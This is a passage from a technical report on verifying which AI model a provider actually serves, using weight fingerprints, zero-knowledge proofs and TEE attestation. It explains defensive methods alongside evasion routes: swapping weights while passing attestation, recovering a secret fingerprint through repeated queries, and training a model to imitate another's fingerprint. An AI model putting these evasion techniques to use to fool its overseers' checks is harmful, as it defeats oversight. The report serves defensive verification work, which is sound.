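The threshold is another weak point, since one that works for these 165 models may not work for others. Nikolic et al., in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, set theirs by measuring how similar unrelated models are. In tests with over 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, they found 80–90% of the models derived from another, and 90–95% of the models they identified as derived were. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that this method and others like it have no provable limit on their errors.

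### Fingerprints computed from the weights

If the provider cooperates, it can compute a fingerprint from the model's weights. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal of this kind, treats all the weights of a model as one long list of numbers, a vector. It compares the directions of two vectors by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models that other developers had derived from LLaMA-7B all scored above 0.99 against the original, while four independently trained models of the same size scored below 0.02. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B while forcing its direction to change, its performance fell to the level of random guessing.

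However, a cheat can change the direction without changing the model's output. If one step multiplies by 2 and the next by 6, he can use 4 and 3 instead and still get 12. He can do something similar with the matrices of a language model, and he can also shuffle the neurons within a layer. Zeng and colleagues therefore combine the weights into three terms that these changes don't affect. On these terms, the derived models scored at least 0.91 and the independent ones at most 0.03.

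Publishing the terms would reveal too much about the weights, so the owner runs the terms through an encoder and an image generator and publishes only the resulting picture. Models with a common origin get similar pictures, which anyone can compare by eye. To compare two particular models more closely, the owners can publish the similarity score.

The scheme needs proof that each picture was correctly derived from the model, because an owner could otherwise publish any picture it liked. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in schemes for proving model theft, where an accuser who secretly departs from the procedure can produce convincing evidence against an innocent party. HuRef attaches one zero-knowledge proof to each picture and another to each score. The similarities were measured on real models, but they are not evidence of how much computation the proofs would need.

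Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, criticise HuRef because its proof has to cover every step up to the finished picture. To make their simpler fingerprint, the owner runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and records the internal values at the last token of each prompt. In each layer, the owner subtracts the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. The difference is the *refusal vector*, the direction in which the model's internal state moves when it is about to refuse. The owner averages these vectors over the middle layers and scales the result to length 1.

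A *SimHash* then shortens the vector to a string of bits, so that similar vectors get similar strings. Each bit records on which side of a random plane the vector lies. Take the vector (3, 1) and four planes given by (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The products are 3, 1, 2 and −1, and writing 1 for each product that is not negative gives 1110. A slightly altered copy with the vector (3, 2) gives 1111. The similarity of two k-bit strings is

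1 − 2 · (number of differing bits) / k

which is 0.5 here. For unrelated vectors it is about 0, because half the bits agree by chance.

Xu and Sheng measured the vectors and hashes of seven base models and 76 models derived from them. The hash identified the right base family, out of six, for all 76. Unrelated models had cosine similarities below 0.1, while two copies with their safety training removed still scored about 0.5. Xu and Sheng suggest a threshold of 0.2 for recognising relatives, but that would be far too low for the evaluator, because she would accept a model that had lost its safety training. A threshold of 0.8 on the hash would suit her better. In Xu and Sheng's results by type of modification, it would accept the quantised copies of all seven base models, which score from 0.816 to 0.875, and reject nearly all the fine-tuned ones, although one scores 0.801 and would be accepted.

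How closely two fingerprints must match therefore depends on what the checker wants to know. *Position*, a conference paper on model identity, argues that people who treat a model as one stable object rarely state the standard of sameness they rely on.

For the proof, Xu and Sheng outline a circuit that would compute the hash from the weights, but they describe their frameworks for public verification as theoretical constructs. They also have not tested the fingerprint against an attacker who trains a model specifically to match or evade it.

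### How much 23 models can show

In *Beneath the Character*, Coslett (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a geometric property of the trained weights is unique to each model and provably impossible to forge. He reports that his verification protocol produced no false acceptances on 23 models, and says he took the underlying measurement on 37 models from four architecture families.

Zero errors in a small sample are compatible with a fairly high error rate. After n independent trials without an error, the highest rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level solves

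(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The 23 models form 253 pairs. If the pairs were independent, p would be about 1.2%, but one unusual model affects 22 of them. If each model counts as a single trial, p is about 12%. The result is promising, but it does not show that false acceptances are rare among the thousands of models in use, many of which are closely related. It also does not show how many honest models the protocol would reject.

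Coslett's series of papers includes 352 theorems that he checked with Coq, a proof assistant. Coq can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but only measurement can show whether real models satisfy those assumptions. One of his own experiments gives some reason for doubt. Coslett trained a model to imitate the fingerprint of a model from another family, and it moved 69.4% of the way there. He attributes this to coincidence, because the model was also learning from a third model, and the direction of that learning happened to lie within 7.8 degrees of the direction to the target. He may be right, but an imitation that got close enough would pass whatever the cause. Coslett's company has patents pending, and nobody outside it seems to have repeated his measurements.

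### Proving a match in zero knowledge

HuRef's pictures and Xu and Sheng's hashes reveal less than the fingerprints they are made from, but both are public, so an imitator can try to match them. Xu and Sheng concede that such hashes do not by themselves resist someone who searches for a match. The owner can avoid giving imitators something to match by publishing only a hiding commitment to the template and proving later that a model matches it. With a 512-bit refusal hash, the procedure would be as follows.

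1. In March, an auditor with access to the weights confirms the template t, and the provider publishes a salted commitment C_t to it. The two sides fix the threshold. A similarity of 0.8 allows 51 differing bits.
2. In June, the provider publishes a commitment C_W to the weights it now serves.
3. It computes the hash h of those weights by the public procedure F, which fixes the prompts, the layers and the random planes.
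4. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows weights W, a template t and two salts s and s′ such that

   Commit(W, s) = C_W and Commit(t, s′) = C_t

   h = F(W)

   Σ (hᵢ + tᵢ − 2·hᵢ·tᵢ) ≤ 51

5. The checker verifies the proof. She also demands a proof of inference, or an attestation, that ties the June replies to C_W.

Each term of the sum is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they agree, so the proof system only has to add 512 terms and check one inequality.

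Most of the computation goes into proving h = F(W), because the proof has to cover a run of the model on every prompt. Xu and Sheng used about 10,000 prompts but found that 500 give nearly the same vector. At 50 tokens each, 500 prompts are 25,000 tokens, which would take just under four minutes of GPU time to prove at FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens a second. All 10,000 would take about 76 minutes. A real system might be slower, but the provider would need only one proof for each version of the model.

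The checker learns from an accepted proof that h and t differ in at most 51 places, but not how many places differ or which ones. HuRef's published score reveals more. The checker also learns something if no proof arrives, because an honest provider cannot make one if its model has drifted too far.

The template stays secret from outsiders but not from the provider, which needs it for step 4. A dishonest provider could train a cheaper model until its hash came within 51 bits of t, and the proof would be valid. Nobody knows how hard that is for refusal vectors. To use a template that the provider has never seen, the checker needs another method.

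### Comparing inside a trusted execution environment

Xu and Sheng also suggest leaving the fingerprints with a trusted third party, who would compare them in a dispute and announce the verdict. This is simple, but the verdict then depends on one organisation. A TEE can take the third party's place.

1. The two sides agree on a comparison program and its threshold, and each obtains an attestation that the TEE is running exactly this program.
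2. The checker encrypts her template so that only the program can read it, and sends it in.
3. The provider sends in its weights in the same way.
4. The program computes the commitment to the weights and measures the fingerprint itself, so that both belong to the same model.
5. It compares the fingerprint with the template, signs "accept" or "reject" together with both commitments and the checker's nonce, and erases the rest.

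Neither side sees the other's secret, so the checker can use questions and templates that the provider does not know. The program can run the model in ordinary floating point, without the overhead of a proof. This method also works for output fingerprints like Bruckner's, if the program itself sends the model the questions. But the provider has to load its weights into a machine that also holds the checker's template, so both sides have to trust the hardware to protect their secrets.

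The signed result discloses one bit about the fingerprints. The program could leak more through its running time, so it should take equally long for every template. It should also store its verdict for each pair of commitments and return the same verdict if the comparison is repeated. Output fingerprints vary from sample to sample, so without a stored verdict the provider could run the comparison 100 times and learn from 60 passes that the model was very close to the threshold.

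### What repeated answers give away

One bit is harmless, but many bits can add up to the whole template. Suppose the template is 1011 and the program accepts one differing bit. An imitator has a candidate, 1111, that passes. He flips one bit at a time and asks again:

| Candidate | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0111 | reject | bit 1 was right |
| 1011 | accept | bit 2 was wrong |
| 1101 | reject | bit 3 was right |
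| 1110 | reject | bit 4 was right |

He now knows the template. This works because 1111 was exactly at the limit, where one more wrong bit leads to rejection. With a 512-bit template, he can get from any accepted candidate to one at the limit in about nine questions, using a binary search over how many bits to flip. After 512 more questions he has every bit. He must start with an accepted candidate, such as a stolen copy or a close relative of the secret model, because a random string would practically never pass.

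The zero-knowledge comparison is less exposed because only someone who knows the template can make a proof, so outsiders cannot test candidate fingerprints. Requiring the program in the TEE to measure the fingerprint itself gives some protection, because an imitator then has to produce a working model for each query instead of flipping a bit in a fingerprint.

Hardware designers face the same problem with *physical unclonable functions*, circuits whose manufacturing differences make each chip respond to test signals in its own way. According to IEEE's *Physical Unclonable Function*, an attacker who has seen several thousand responses from a chip with one common design can train a model to predict the rest. Yu, Hiller and colleagues designed an authentication protocol for devices that need to identify themselves only a limited number of times. A registry could set a similar limit for each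 template. Fifty answers would reveal at most 50 bits, leaving most of a 512-bit template unknown.

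## Attesting the machine that runs the model

Two parties who compare fingerprints inside a TEE have to know which program the machine is running before they send it their secrets. Attestation gives them evidence of this, and an ordinary chat service can offer it too. In June the evaluator could learn which software the provider's machine has loaded and, if the provider takes an extra step, which weights. The provider then doesn't have to compute a proof for each reply, but the evaluator has to trust the hardware and the companies that make it.

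### One check, step by step

Suppose the service runs on a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The serving software runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps out the *hypervisor*, the host software that manages virtual machines. The GPU runs in a confidential mode that NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes this as extending the trust boundary beyond the CPU.

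Intel (2026) warns that attesting the GPU alone is not enough, because the protected virtual machine establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data sent to it. According to Alibaba Cloud, the GPU and its driver agree on keys during start-up, and from then on only encrypted data crosses the connection between the CPU and GPU.

The check runs as follows.

1. The evaluator sends a nonce to the virtual machine.
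2. The software there asks the CPU for a report. It contains a launch measurement, four runtime registers and a 64-byte data field that the software can fill as it likes, here with the nonce. Intel's signing software on the same server turns the report into a *quote*, a signed version that outsiders can verify.
3. The software passes the nonce to the GPU, which returns its own signed report on its firmware, driver and hardware status.
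4. The evaluator receives both reports and checks them.

The launch measurement is a hash of what the virtual machine contained when it started, mainly its firmware. The runtime registers cover what it loaded afterwards. The data field can also hold the hash of a public key, so that the machine can later sign its replies. The GPU signs with a private key. NVIDIA says that the factory fuses this key into the chip and that no software can read it.

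In step 4 the evaluator has several things to look at:

| What she checks | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|
| Both reports contain her nonce | The provider is replaying an old report |
| The signatures chain back to Intel and NVIDIA | The report does not come from genuine hardware |
| The certificates are valid and nobody has revoked them | The chip maker no longer trusts the key |
| Firmware and driver versions are recent enough | The machine has a known security flaw |
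| Debugging is off | The operator may be able to read or change the running program |
| The measurements equal the reference values | The machine has loaded different software |

Intel publishes a sample attestation result for two Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. For each GPU, the result lists the driver version, the firmware version, whether the nonce matched, the debugging status and the status of three certificate chains. One chain is for the GPU's report, and the other two are for NVIDIA's *reference integrity manifests*, which are signed lists of the measurements that a given driver or firmware version should produce.

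NVIDIA can publish such lists because it writes the GPU's firmware and driver. A list for the provider's virtual machine has to come from the provider or an auditor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same program. A checker can then read the source, build the program, compute its measurement and use that as the reference value. Every stage of the build has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the final image. A provider that keeps its serving code secret could let an auditor carry out these checks and sign the resulting value.

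The evaluator can also leave the checking to Intel's online service, which verifies the CPU's quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to a similar service at NVIDIA, and returns one signed token with both results. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. This saves her work, but if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, she gets no token. Intel also offers a local verifier for the GPU evidence, but it still fetches the manifests and the revocation status from NVIDIA.

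Two valid reports with the same nonce show that both are recent, but not that the virtual machine is using that GPU. The provider could have obtained the report from another server's GPU. To address this, Secret Network puts the GPU report's nonce in the CPU's data field, so that the CPU's quote refers to one particular GPU report. The evaluator still has to trust that the attested software requested that report from the GPU it uses.

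### Replaying the log

Software can add to a runtime register but cannot overwrite it. According to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, each register starts at zero, and software *extends* it by having the CPU compute

new value = SHA384(old value, measurement)

where SHA384 is a hash function with a 48-byte output. The firmware extends register 0 with configuration data. Register 1 covers the kernel (the core of the operating system), the parameters it starts with and its initial file system. Other registers are free for the application. Phala, a confidential computing platform, extends register 3 with the hash of a file that lists the programs to run, an identifier for the machine and the source of its disk keys.

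A register stays the same size however many measurements go into it, so the machine also keeps a log of them. The checker recalculates the register's value from the log and compares it with the value in the signed quote.

We can reuse the two-digit stand-in for a hash from the Merkle tree example. It is the last two digits of 3x + 7y + 1, where x is now the old value and y is the measurement. Suppose the log has three entries: the serving program, its settings and the weights, whose root was 89 in that example.

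| Log entry | Measurement | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 00 |
| Serving program | 25 | 3·0 + 7·25 + 1 = 176 | 76 |
| Settings | 31 | 3·76 + 7·31 + 1 = 446 | 46 |
| Root of the weights | 89 | 3·46 + 7·89 + 1 = 762 | 62 |

If the machine had loaded the model with the retrained layer, whose root was 87, the register would hold 48. The provider could still send a log that lists 89, but the evaluator's replay would give 62, which wouldn't match the 48 in the signed quote. The final value also depends on the order of loading, so the register ends at 14 if the program and the settings are swapped.

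The provider might try to restore the register to 62 by adding another entry. This works with the stand-in function, since extending 48 with the value 31 gives 62, but finding such an entry is infeasible with SHA-384.

However, the CPU hashes whatever value the software supplies. A dishonest program could extend the register with 89 and then load other weights. The third entry is therefore only as reliable as the program that made it. The evaluator has to identify that program from the first entry and compare it with a reference value. The kernel measures the serving program, the firmware measures the kernel, and the launch measurement covers the firmware. She needs a reference value for every stage, because one dishonest stage could falsify all the later entries.

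### Why the usual reports miss the weights

The third entry in the example does not appear by default, because standard reports cover only firmware, the operating system and sometimes the application. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference in TEEs, explains that the hardware measures a machine when it starts, and the serving software reads the weights from disk later. The GPU's report doesn't cover the weights either, because it describes the GPU's own firmware, driver and status, not the contents of its memory.

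A provider could therefore enrol model A, load model B, and pass every check in the table above. Both reports would still be accurate, because the serving program is the one the evaluator expects, and it runs equally well with either model.

The gap is wider in large installations. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system based on Kubernetes, which distributes programs over many machines. Each protected virtual machine runs several groups of programs, which Kubernetes assigns only after the machine has started. Two groups on the same machine have the same attestation even if they run different software. The evaluator would need evidence about the individual program before she could ask about its weights.

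A provider can make the attestation report cover the weights by storing them on a measured read-only volume or by hashing them as they load.

### A read-only volume with a measured root

Tinfoil's Modelwrap tool uses the first method. It downloads a particular version of a model, puts the files in a fixed order, packs them into a read-only disk image, and builds a Merkle tree over the image. The root of the tree goes on the kernel's command line, the list of parameters the kernel starts with. The hardware's measurements include that line, so the attestation covers the root before the machine reads any weights.

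A standard part of Linux called *dm-verity* then checks each read against the root. Whenever the serving program reads a 4,096-byte block, the kernel hashes it, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the measured value. If they differ, the read fails. The serving program needs no changes, because its reads return either the right data or an error. Android phones have protected their system software this way since 2013.

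The tree takes little space. One 4,096-byte block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so each level of the tree is 128 times smaller than the one below. The total overhead is

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.8%

which agrees with Tinfoil's measurements. A model of 200 GB has about 49 million blocks, and its tree takes up about 1.6 GB.

Every read needs checking because the host controls the disk. If the machine verified a signature on the files only once, the host could supply the genuine files for that check and different ones a moment later, when the serving program loads the model. Tinfoil gives this as its reason for not relying on signed model files.

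The measured root guarantees only the data read from that volume. The evaluator must also know that the serving program reads its weights only from there and not, for instance, over a network. An adapter loaded from another disk would change the model without changing the root. Where the program reads weights from depends on its code and settings, so she needs reference values for both.

### Hashing the weights as they load

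With the second method, an attested loader reads the weights into protected memory, hashes them there, and extends a runtime register with the hash before it accepts any requests. This hash is the third entry in the example log. The loader has to hash the same copy that it passes to the GPU. If it hashed the files on disk and then read them again, the host could swap them between the two reads.

This method suits a service that changes models without restarting, because each new model adds an entry to the log. But the evaluator sees only the entries made before her check. If the loader switches models after she attests the machine, her quote is out of date, and she has to send another nonce to find out. With a read-only volume, the provider has to restart the machine with a new command line to serve another model, as long as the measured software accepts weights only from that volume.

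### Comparing the result with the enrolled root

The value in the report will usually differ from the enrolled root even when the weights are the same, because the two are computed differently. The enrolment described earlier hashes the model layer by layer with secret salts, while Tinfoil's tool hashes a disk image, including file names and configuration files, in blocks of 4,096 bytes.

One solution is to enrol both the commitment to the weights and the root of the disk image. The evaluator's signed statement would list them, and an auditor would confirm that they belong to the same model. Alternatively, the attested loader can compute the enrolled commitment itself, using salts that the provider sends it in encrypted form. The log entry is then the same value as in the March record, so the evaluator only has to compare two strings. She can use the same record for zero-knowledge proofs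 if the commitment supports them.

Anyone can recompute Modelwrap's root for an open-weight model. For a closed model, Tinfoil lets the owner build the image from private weights. Customers can then check that the root stays the same, but they still need someone to vouch that it belongs to the named model.

An unsalted root in the report would again let outsiders test candidate files. The provider can avoid this by encrypting the volume and building the tree over the encrypted data. The root then reveals nothing useful to anyone without the key. It still fixes the model in practice, because decrypting the same data with a different key would produce noise.

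### How long the hashing takes

At the rate of one gigabyte per second used earlier, hashing a 200 GB model takes 200 seconds. Tinfoil's own figures suggest a similar time. Its tool needed 4 minutes and 5 seconds to build the image for a model of 183 GB, which is about 0.75 GB per second. At that rate 200 GB would take

200 / 0.75 ≈ 270 seconds

or four and a half minutes. This includes the time for writing the image, so the hashing alone is faster. A Merkle tree also lets several processor cores work on different parts of the model. Eight cores at one gigabyte per second each would finish in 25 seconds, if the disk could supply the data that quickly.

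Building the image is a one-time task, but with dm-verity the machine verifies the blocks each time it loads the model. Tinfoil reports that this makes loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, verification doesn't slow replies.

### Releasing the key only to an attested machine

So far the provider has run its own machines. A developer may also want to place its model in someone else's data centre, where the operator could copy the files. *Attestation-gated key release* prevents this by keeping the weights encrypted until a machine has passed the check. Pattern Labs, which now calls itself Irregular, and Anthropic give this sequence:

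1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a key service. The encrypted files can lie in ordinary storage.
2. The protected machine starts, creates a temporary pair of keys, and requests an attestation that contains the public one.
3. The key service verifies the attestation against its policy, encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
4. The machine recovers the weight key with its temporary private key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them.

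The host relays all these messages, but it can't read the weight key because the temporary private key never leaves protected memory. If the attestation did not contain the public key, the host could substitute its own and read the weight key.

The key service becomes the most attractive target for attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run it. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but someone who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights anywhere. A service on the developer's own machine removes that risk, but the developer has to build it securely and reach it over an outside network. Running the service inside the TEE means the key never leaves protected memory, but this is hard to engineer, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key.

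If the developer finds a flaw in an old version of the loader, it also has to remove that version from the policy. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, pass attestation with it, and exploit the flaw to get the weights. On Confidential AI's shared machines, all the programs on one machine had the same attestation, so any of them could have obtained a secret meant for another. The company had to give each program its own identity.

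Key release protects the developer from the operator, but it helps the evaluator less because she is worried about the developer. A developer that runs the key service can release the key for model B to a machine with the same measurements. The evaluator would learn more if an independent party ran the service and released only the key for the enrolled weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) mentions that the company is exploring designs in which other parties validate the code and manage their own key servers, although it presents them as a way to protect data. Even with an independent key service, she would have to establish that her reply came from a machine that had received the key.

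### The Weight Custody Manifest

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for key release from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. The developer signs the conditions for releasing the weight key. A protected program then requests a single-use challenge from a *key broker* and returns an attestation that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the program and a transport key. The developer can require attestation from the GPU as well as the CPU. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the weight key so that only this program can use it. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

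The release is a developer preview with a specification, a Python toolkit and a public suite of 91 tests. The tests use synthetic evidence and certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPU reports. In the public demonstration, the broker and the protected program run in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests therefore shows that the reference code follows its own rules, such as withholding a key after a mismatch, but not that a particular server isolates the program or that the code would reject a forged report from a real GPU.

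OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. Anyone planning to rely on the standard would have to repeat such a test on their own machines. The standard also provides no way to distinguish a genuine chip's signature from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted from the chip, and OPAQUE cites published physical attacks that extract such keys.

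The conditions in the manifest are a signed record of which software may run which weights. A registry could store them next to the commitment to help verify a model's identity. The evaluator would still need the broker's evidence that a machine met those conditions.

### What confidential mode costs

NVIDIA has measured how much slower a large model runs in confidential mode, though these are a vendor's figures for its own product. It ran Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token, on a server with its Blackwell Ultra GPUs and Intel TDX. Each reply had 1,024 tokens. The table gives the loss in throughput, which is the number of tokens each GPU produces per second.

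| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024 prompt tokens | Loss with 8,192 prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA summarises this as up to 98% of normal performance, but 12 of the 14 settings fell below 98%. The overhead is still small, and far less than that of FlashProve's proofs. In the worst of these settings, a service that needs 100 GPUs would need about eight more (100/0.925 ≈ 108).

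The loss comes mainly from the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Encryption slows the transfers and adds a delay each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work, so work sent in many small pieces is slowed more than work sent in a few large ones. NVIDIA's test used recent changes to the serving software that reduce these delays, and a provider with older or different software could lose more. Both sides of the comparison ran in a virtual machine, so a provider that now runs its model directly on the server would have to add any slowdown from the virtual machine itself.

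These figures exclude attestation because it normally happens once, at start-up. A checker who wants fresh evidence can request a new quote at any time. The machine computes a few signatures to produce it and doesn't need to run the model again.

### Designs from Anthropic, Google and Apple

Large AI companies have published designs for attested inference, mostly to protect users' data or the weights. The same attestation methods could also show which model is running.

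In Anthropic's design, only a small trusted program called a loader handles decrypted data. It decrypts incoming weights and requests, passes them to the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) and returns encrypted results. Most of the serving software stays outside the loader, where engineers can change it often without weakening the protection. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. A security chip measures each stage of the loader's start-up, and a key server releases the decryption keys if the measurements are right.

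Not all accelerators support confidential computing, so Anthropic relied on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor. The joint paper with Pattern Labs notes that without native support in the accelerator, data travels to it unencrypted, which makes some attacks possible. In June 2025, Anthropic called the work a sketch and said it was too early to predict which features would result.

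Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the loader independent of the model, so that one audited program can serve many models and contain no secrets. Its measurement is therefore the same whichever model it loads. An evaluator who verified the attestation would know that a trustworthy loader was running, but not whether it held the March weights. The loader could supply evidence of which weights it held by hashing them after decryption and adding the hash to its measurements. This would be a small change, because the loader already handles every byte of the weights.

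Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a working service that runs Gemini models for features on users' devices. The device connects to a front-end server in a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor, and the two attest to each other. The front end forwards the request over encrypted channels to model servers on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The TPU platform is not a standard TEE, but Google considers its security comparable and says nobody can open a command line on it, even in an emergency.

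Google's internal systems, not the device, check the model servers. They compare each server's attestation with internal reference values and give the server credentials only if it passes. The device trusts the front end, which trusts the next server in the chain. An outside checker therefore depends on Google to set the reference values and apply them correctly. Google publishes hashes of the application programs in a public ledger before they handle any traffic, and an outside auditor has reviewed the design. In November 2025, Google still planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and confirm that it contained only approved programs. The ledger, as Google describes it, covers programs but not weights, so it would not reveal a change from one Gemini model to another.

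Apple uses almost the same hardware as the worked example. Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of its AI features would run on Google's servers, with Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised, so one stolen vendor key should not be enough to forge a report. It also keeps an append-only record of every server in the fleet, in the style of a public log, and holds the attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input.

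Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and the company promises to publish all the programs for inspection. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. An evaluator checking a model's identity could ask for the same two-vendor rule. This would protect her if one chip maker's keys leaked, but not if the provider had left the weights out of the attestation report.

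## What a valid hardware attestation leaves open

The service could be running another model even if every check of the provider's machine succeeds. The signatures may chain back to Intel and NVIDIA, both reports may contain the evaluator's nonce, and each measurement may match its reference value, but these checks rest on assumptions that the evaluator can't test from the reports alone.

### Software and data that nobody measured

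Standard attestation reports leave out the weights, and they can also leave out an adapter or extra code. The code is easy to overlook because some model files include small programs that the serving software runs when it loads the model, and a service may download a plug-in hours after it starts.

The host can also supply unmeasured data during start-up. It gives each virtual machine tables that describe the hardware, and these include short programs that the kernel runs with access to all of the machine's memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a June 2026 survey by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, researchers have shown that a malicious host can use these programs to reach protected memory. Intel's firmware can measure the tables, but Google Cloud publishes no signed values to compare the measurements with. On Microsoft's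 Azure, the launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software beneath the customer's operating system, so an evaluator who checked only that value would learn nothing about the model provider's software.

None of this appears in the reports. An auditor can read the source code to check whether the serving program accepts anything from outside the measured volume. A proof of inference for a few random replies would expose different weights, and a fingerprint would probably expose a very different model. The provider can reduce the risk with a program that refuses all unmeasured input and has no general network access, but an intruder may still exploit a bug in it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the risks that its design doesn't cover.

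### Reference values that the checker cannot reproduce

If the expected hash comes from the provider, a match shows only that the machine runs whatever code the provider hashed, which could be a loader that misreports which model it loaded.

A reproducible build lets outsiders compute the hash themselves. Ordinary builds vary between runs because the tools insert timestamps and file paths or process files in a different order. To prevent this, the developer fixes the version of every tool and library, replaces dates with a constant and sorts the files. Two people then build the software separately and compare results. OPAQUE did this for its Weight Custody Manifest toolkit, and Help Net Security reports identical output across 5,948 files.

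The cloud company's software often fails this test. Google publishes its start-up firmware as a finished program and signs the measurements, but it keeps the source code private. Microsoft has published the source code of its Azure layer, but no way to rebuild the exact program. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that a checker can verify the measurement of such a layer only if its source code is open. A provider could make its own image fully reproducible and still depend on a layer that only the cloud company can vouch for.

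If the provider keeps its code secret, an auditor can examine it and a *transparency log* can record its hash. This is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot alter old ones unnoticed. The list is a Merkle tree. With the two-digit stand-in for a hash, suppose the first four entries have the root 89 and the next four have the root 35. The new root is

3·89 + 7·35 + 1 = 513, which gives 13

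Anyone who noted the 89 can combine it with 35, get 13, and conclude that the first four entries are unchanged. The operator supplies about 20 hashes to show that one program is in a log of a million entries.

If the evaluator accepts only logged measurements, the provider cannot run a special build without publishing its hash, and an auditor can ask about any hash they haven't examined. The log's operator could show different logs to different people, so checkers have to compare the log's root hashes or rely on independent witnesses who do. A dishonest program can also be logged, so inclusion doesn't show that a program is honest.

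### Changes after start-up

A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements describe the software as it was when it was loaded. If an intruder exploited a bug in April and changed the running program, a June report would contain the same values as a March one, because nothing extended a measurement register.

A model change that goes through an attested loader is recorded. Software can't remove an entry from a runtime register, so if a machine loads model A, then B, then A again, all three loads stay in its log until it restarts. AMD's SEV-SNP, the counterpart of Intel TDX, has no such registers, and Rezabek and colleagues note that its measurement covers only the launch. A provider with AMD processors would do better to keep the model on a read-only volume whose root hash is part of the launch measurement.

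Restarting clears the registers, so the evaluator should repeat the check at unpredictable times. Suppose the provider restarts its machines every night and serves a cheaper model for two hours. One check a day at a random time has a 1 in 12 chance of falling in that period. The chance that 30 daily checks all miss it is

(11/12)³⁰ ≈ 7%

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which other members keep collecting reports from each machine after start-up and have them verified.

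The calculation assumes that the checked machine serves customers. A provider could run the claimed model on a single server reserved for the evaluator, so she should request the report as part of an ordinary session. Some platforms don't support this yet. In May 2026 the Secret Network Foundation (2026) offered attestation for each virtual machine but listed attestation for each session as a future feature.

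### The chip maker's keys and judgement

Intel certifies its processors' attestation keys and decides which firmware versions are current. Rezabek and colleagues treat the chip maker's key infrastructure as a single root of trust and do not try to defend against a backdoor in it. The Ritual employee suggests in the survey that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material, which a government could then demand, but labels this speculation.

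When a key leaks, the chip maker can *revoke* the key's certificate by adding its serial number to a signed list that checkers download. When a flaw appears in the firmware, the maker can fix it and stop rating older versions as current. The evaluator needs a recent copy of this information, or she may accept a key that the maker has already withdrawn. Neither remedy works until the maker learns of the problem.

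The firmware version in a report can also be false. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that obtained the root key seed of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, so reports from those processors no longer prove that their firmware is up to date. Tom's Hardware covers Fabricked, another 2026 attack, in which a malicious cloud host could forge AMD attestation reports without physical access. A checker can refuse reports from affected processors until a reliable fix exists.

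A data-centre operator can add its own certificate to each device it receives. According to the Open Compute Project, checkers can then verify reports against the operator's root key instead of the manufacturer's. They will then accept only devices the operator has handled. This doesn't help if someone extracts a device's key, because the operator's certificate covers that same key.

An appraisal service verifies reports on behalf of checkers. Secret Network has built Intel's service into its virtual machines, and its foundation describes Intel as an independent third party with no operational stake in the customer's workload. Intel is independent of the host, so the company running the server no longer judges its own evidence. A customer can also have the report checked against her own policy. But Intel makes the processor, certifies its key and decides which firmware is acceptable. Its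 service would probably accept a forgery signed with a leaked key if Intel didn't know about the leak. Secret Network allows customers to request tokens under several policies, but Intel signs all of them.

A verifier run by someone other than Intel would catch mistakes in Intel's service, such as a badly applied policy, but it would still rely on Intel's certificates and revocation data.

### Physical access

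Three results from autumn 2025 showed what an attacker can do with physical access to a server:

- *WireTap* obtained a signing key from servers with SGX, an older Intel TEE, and used it to forge attestation reports.
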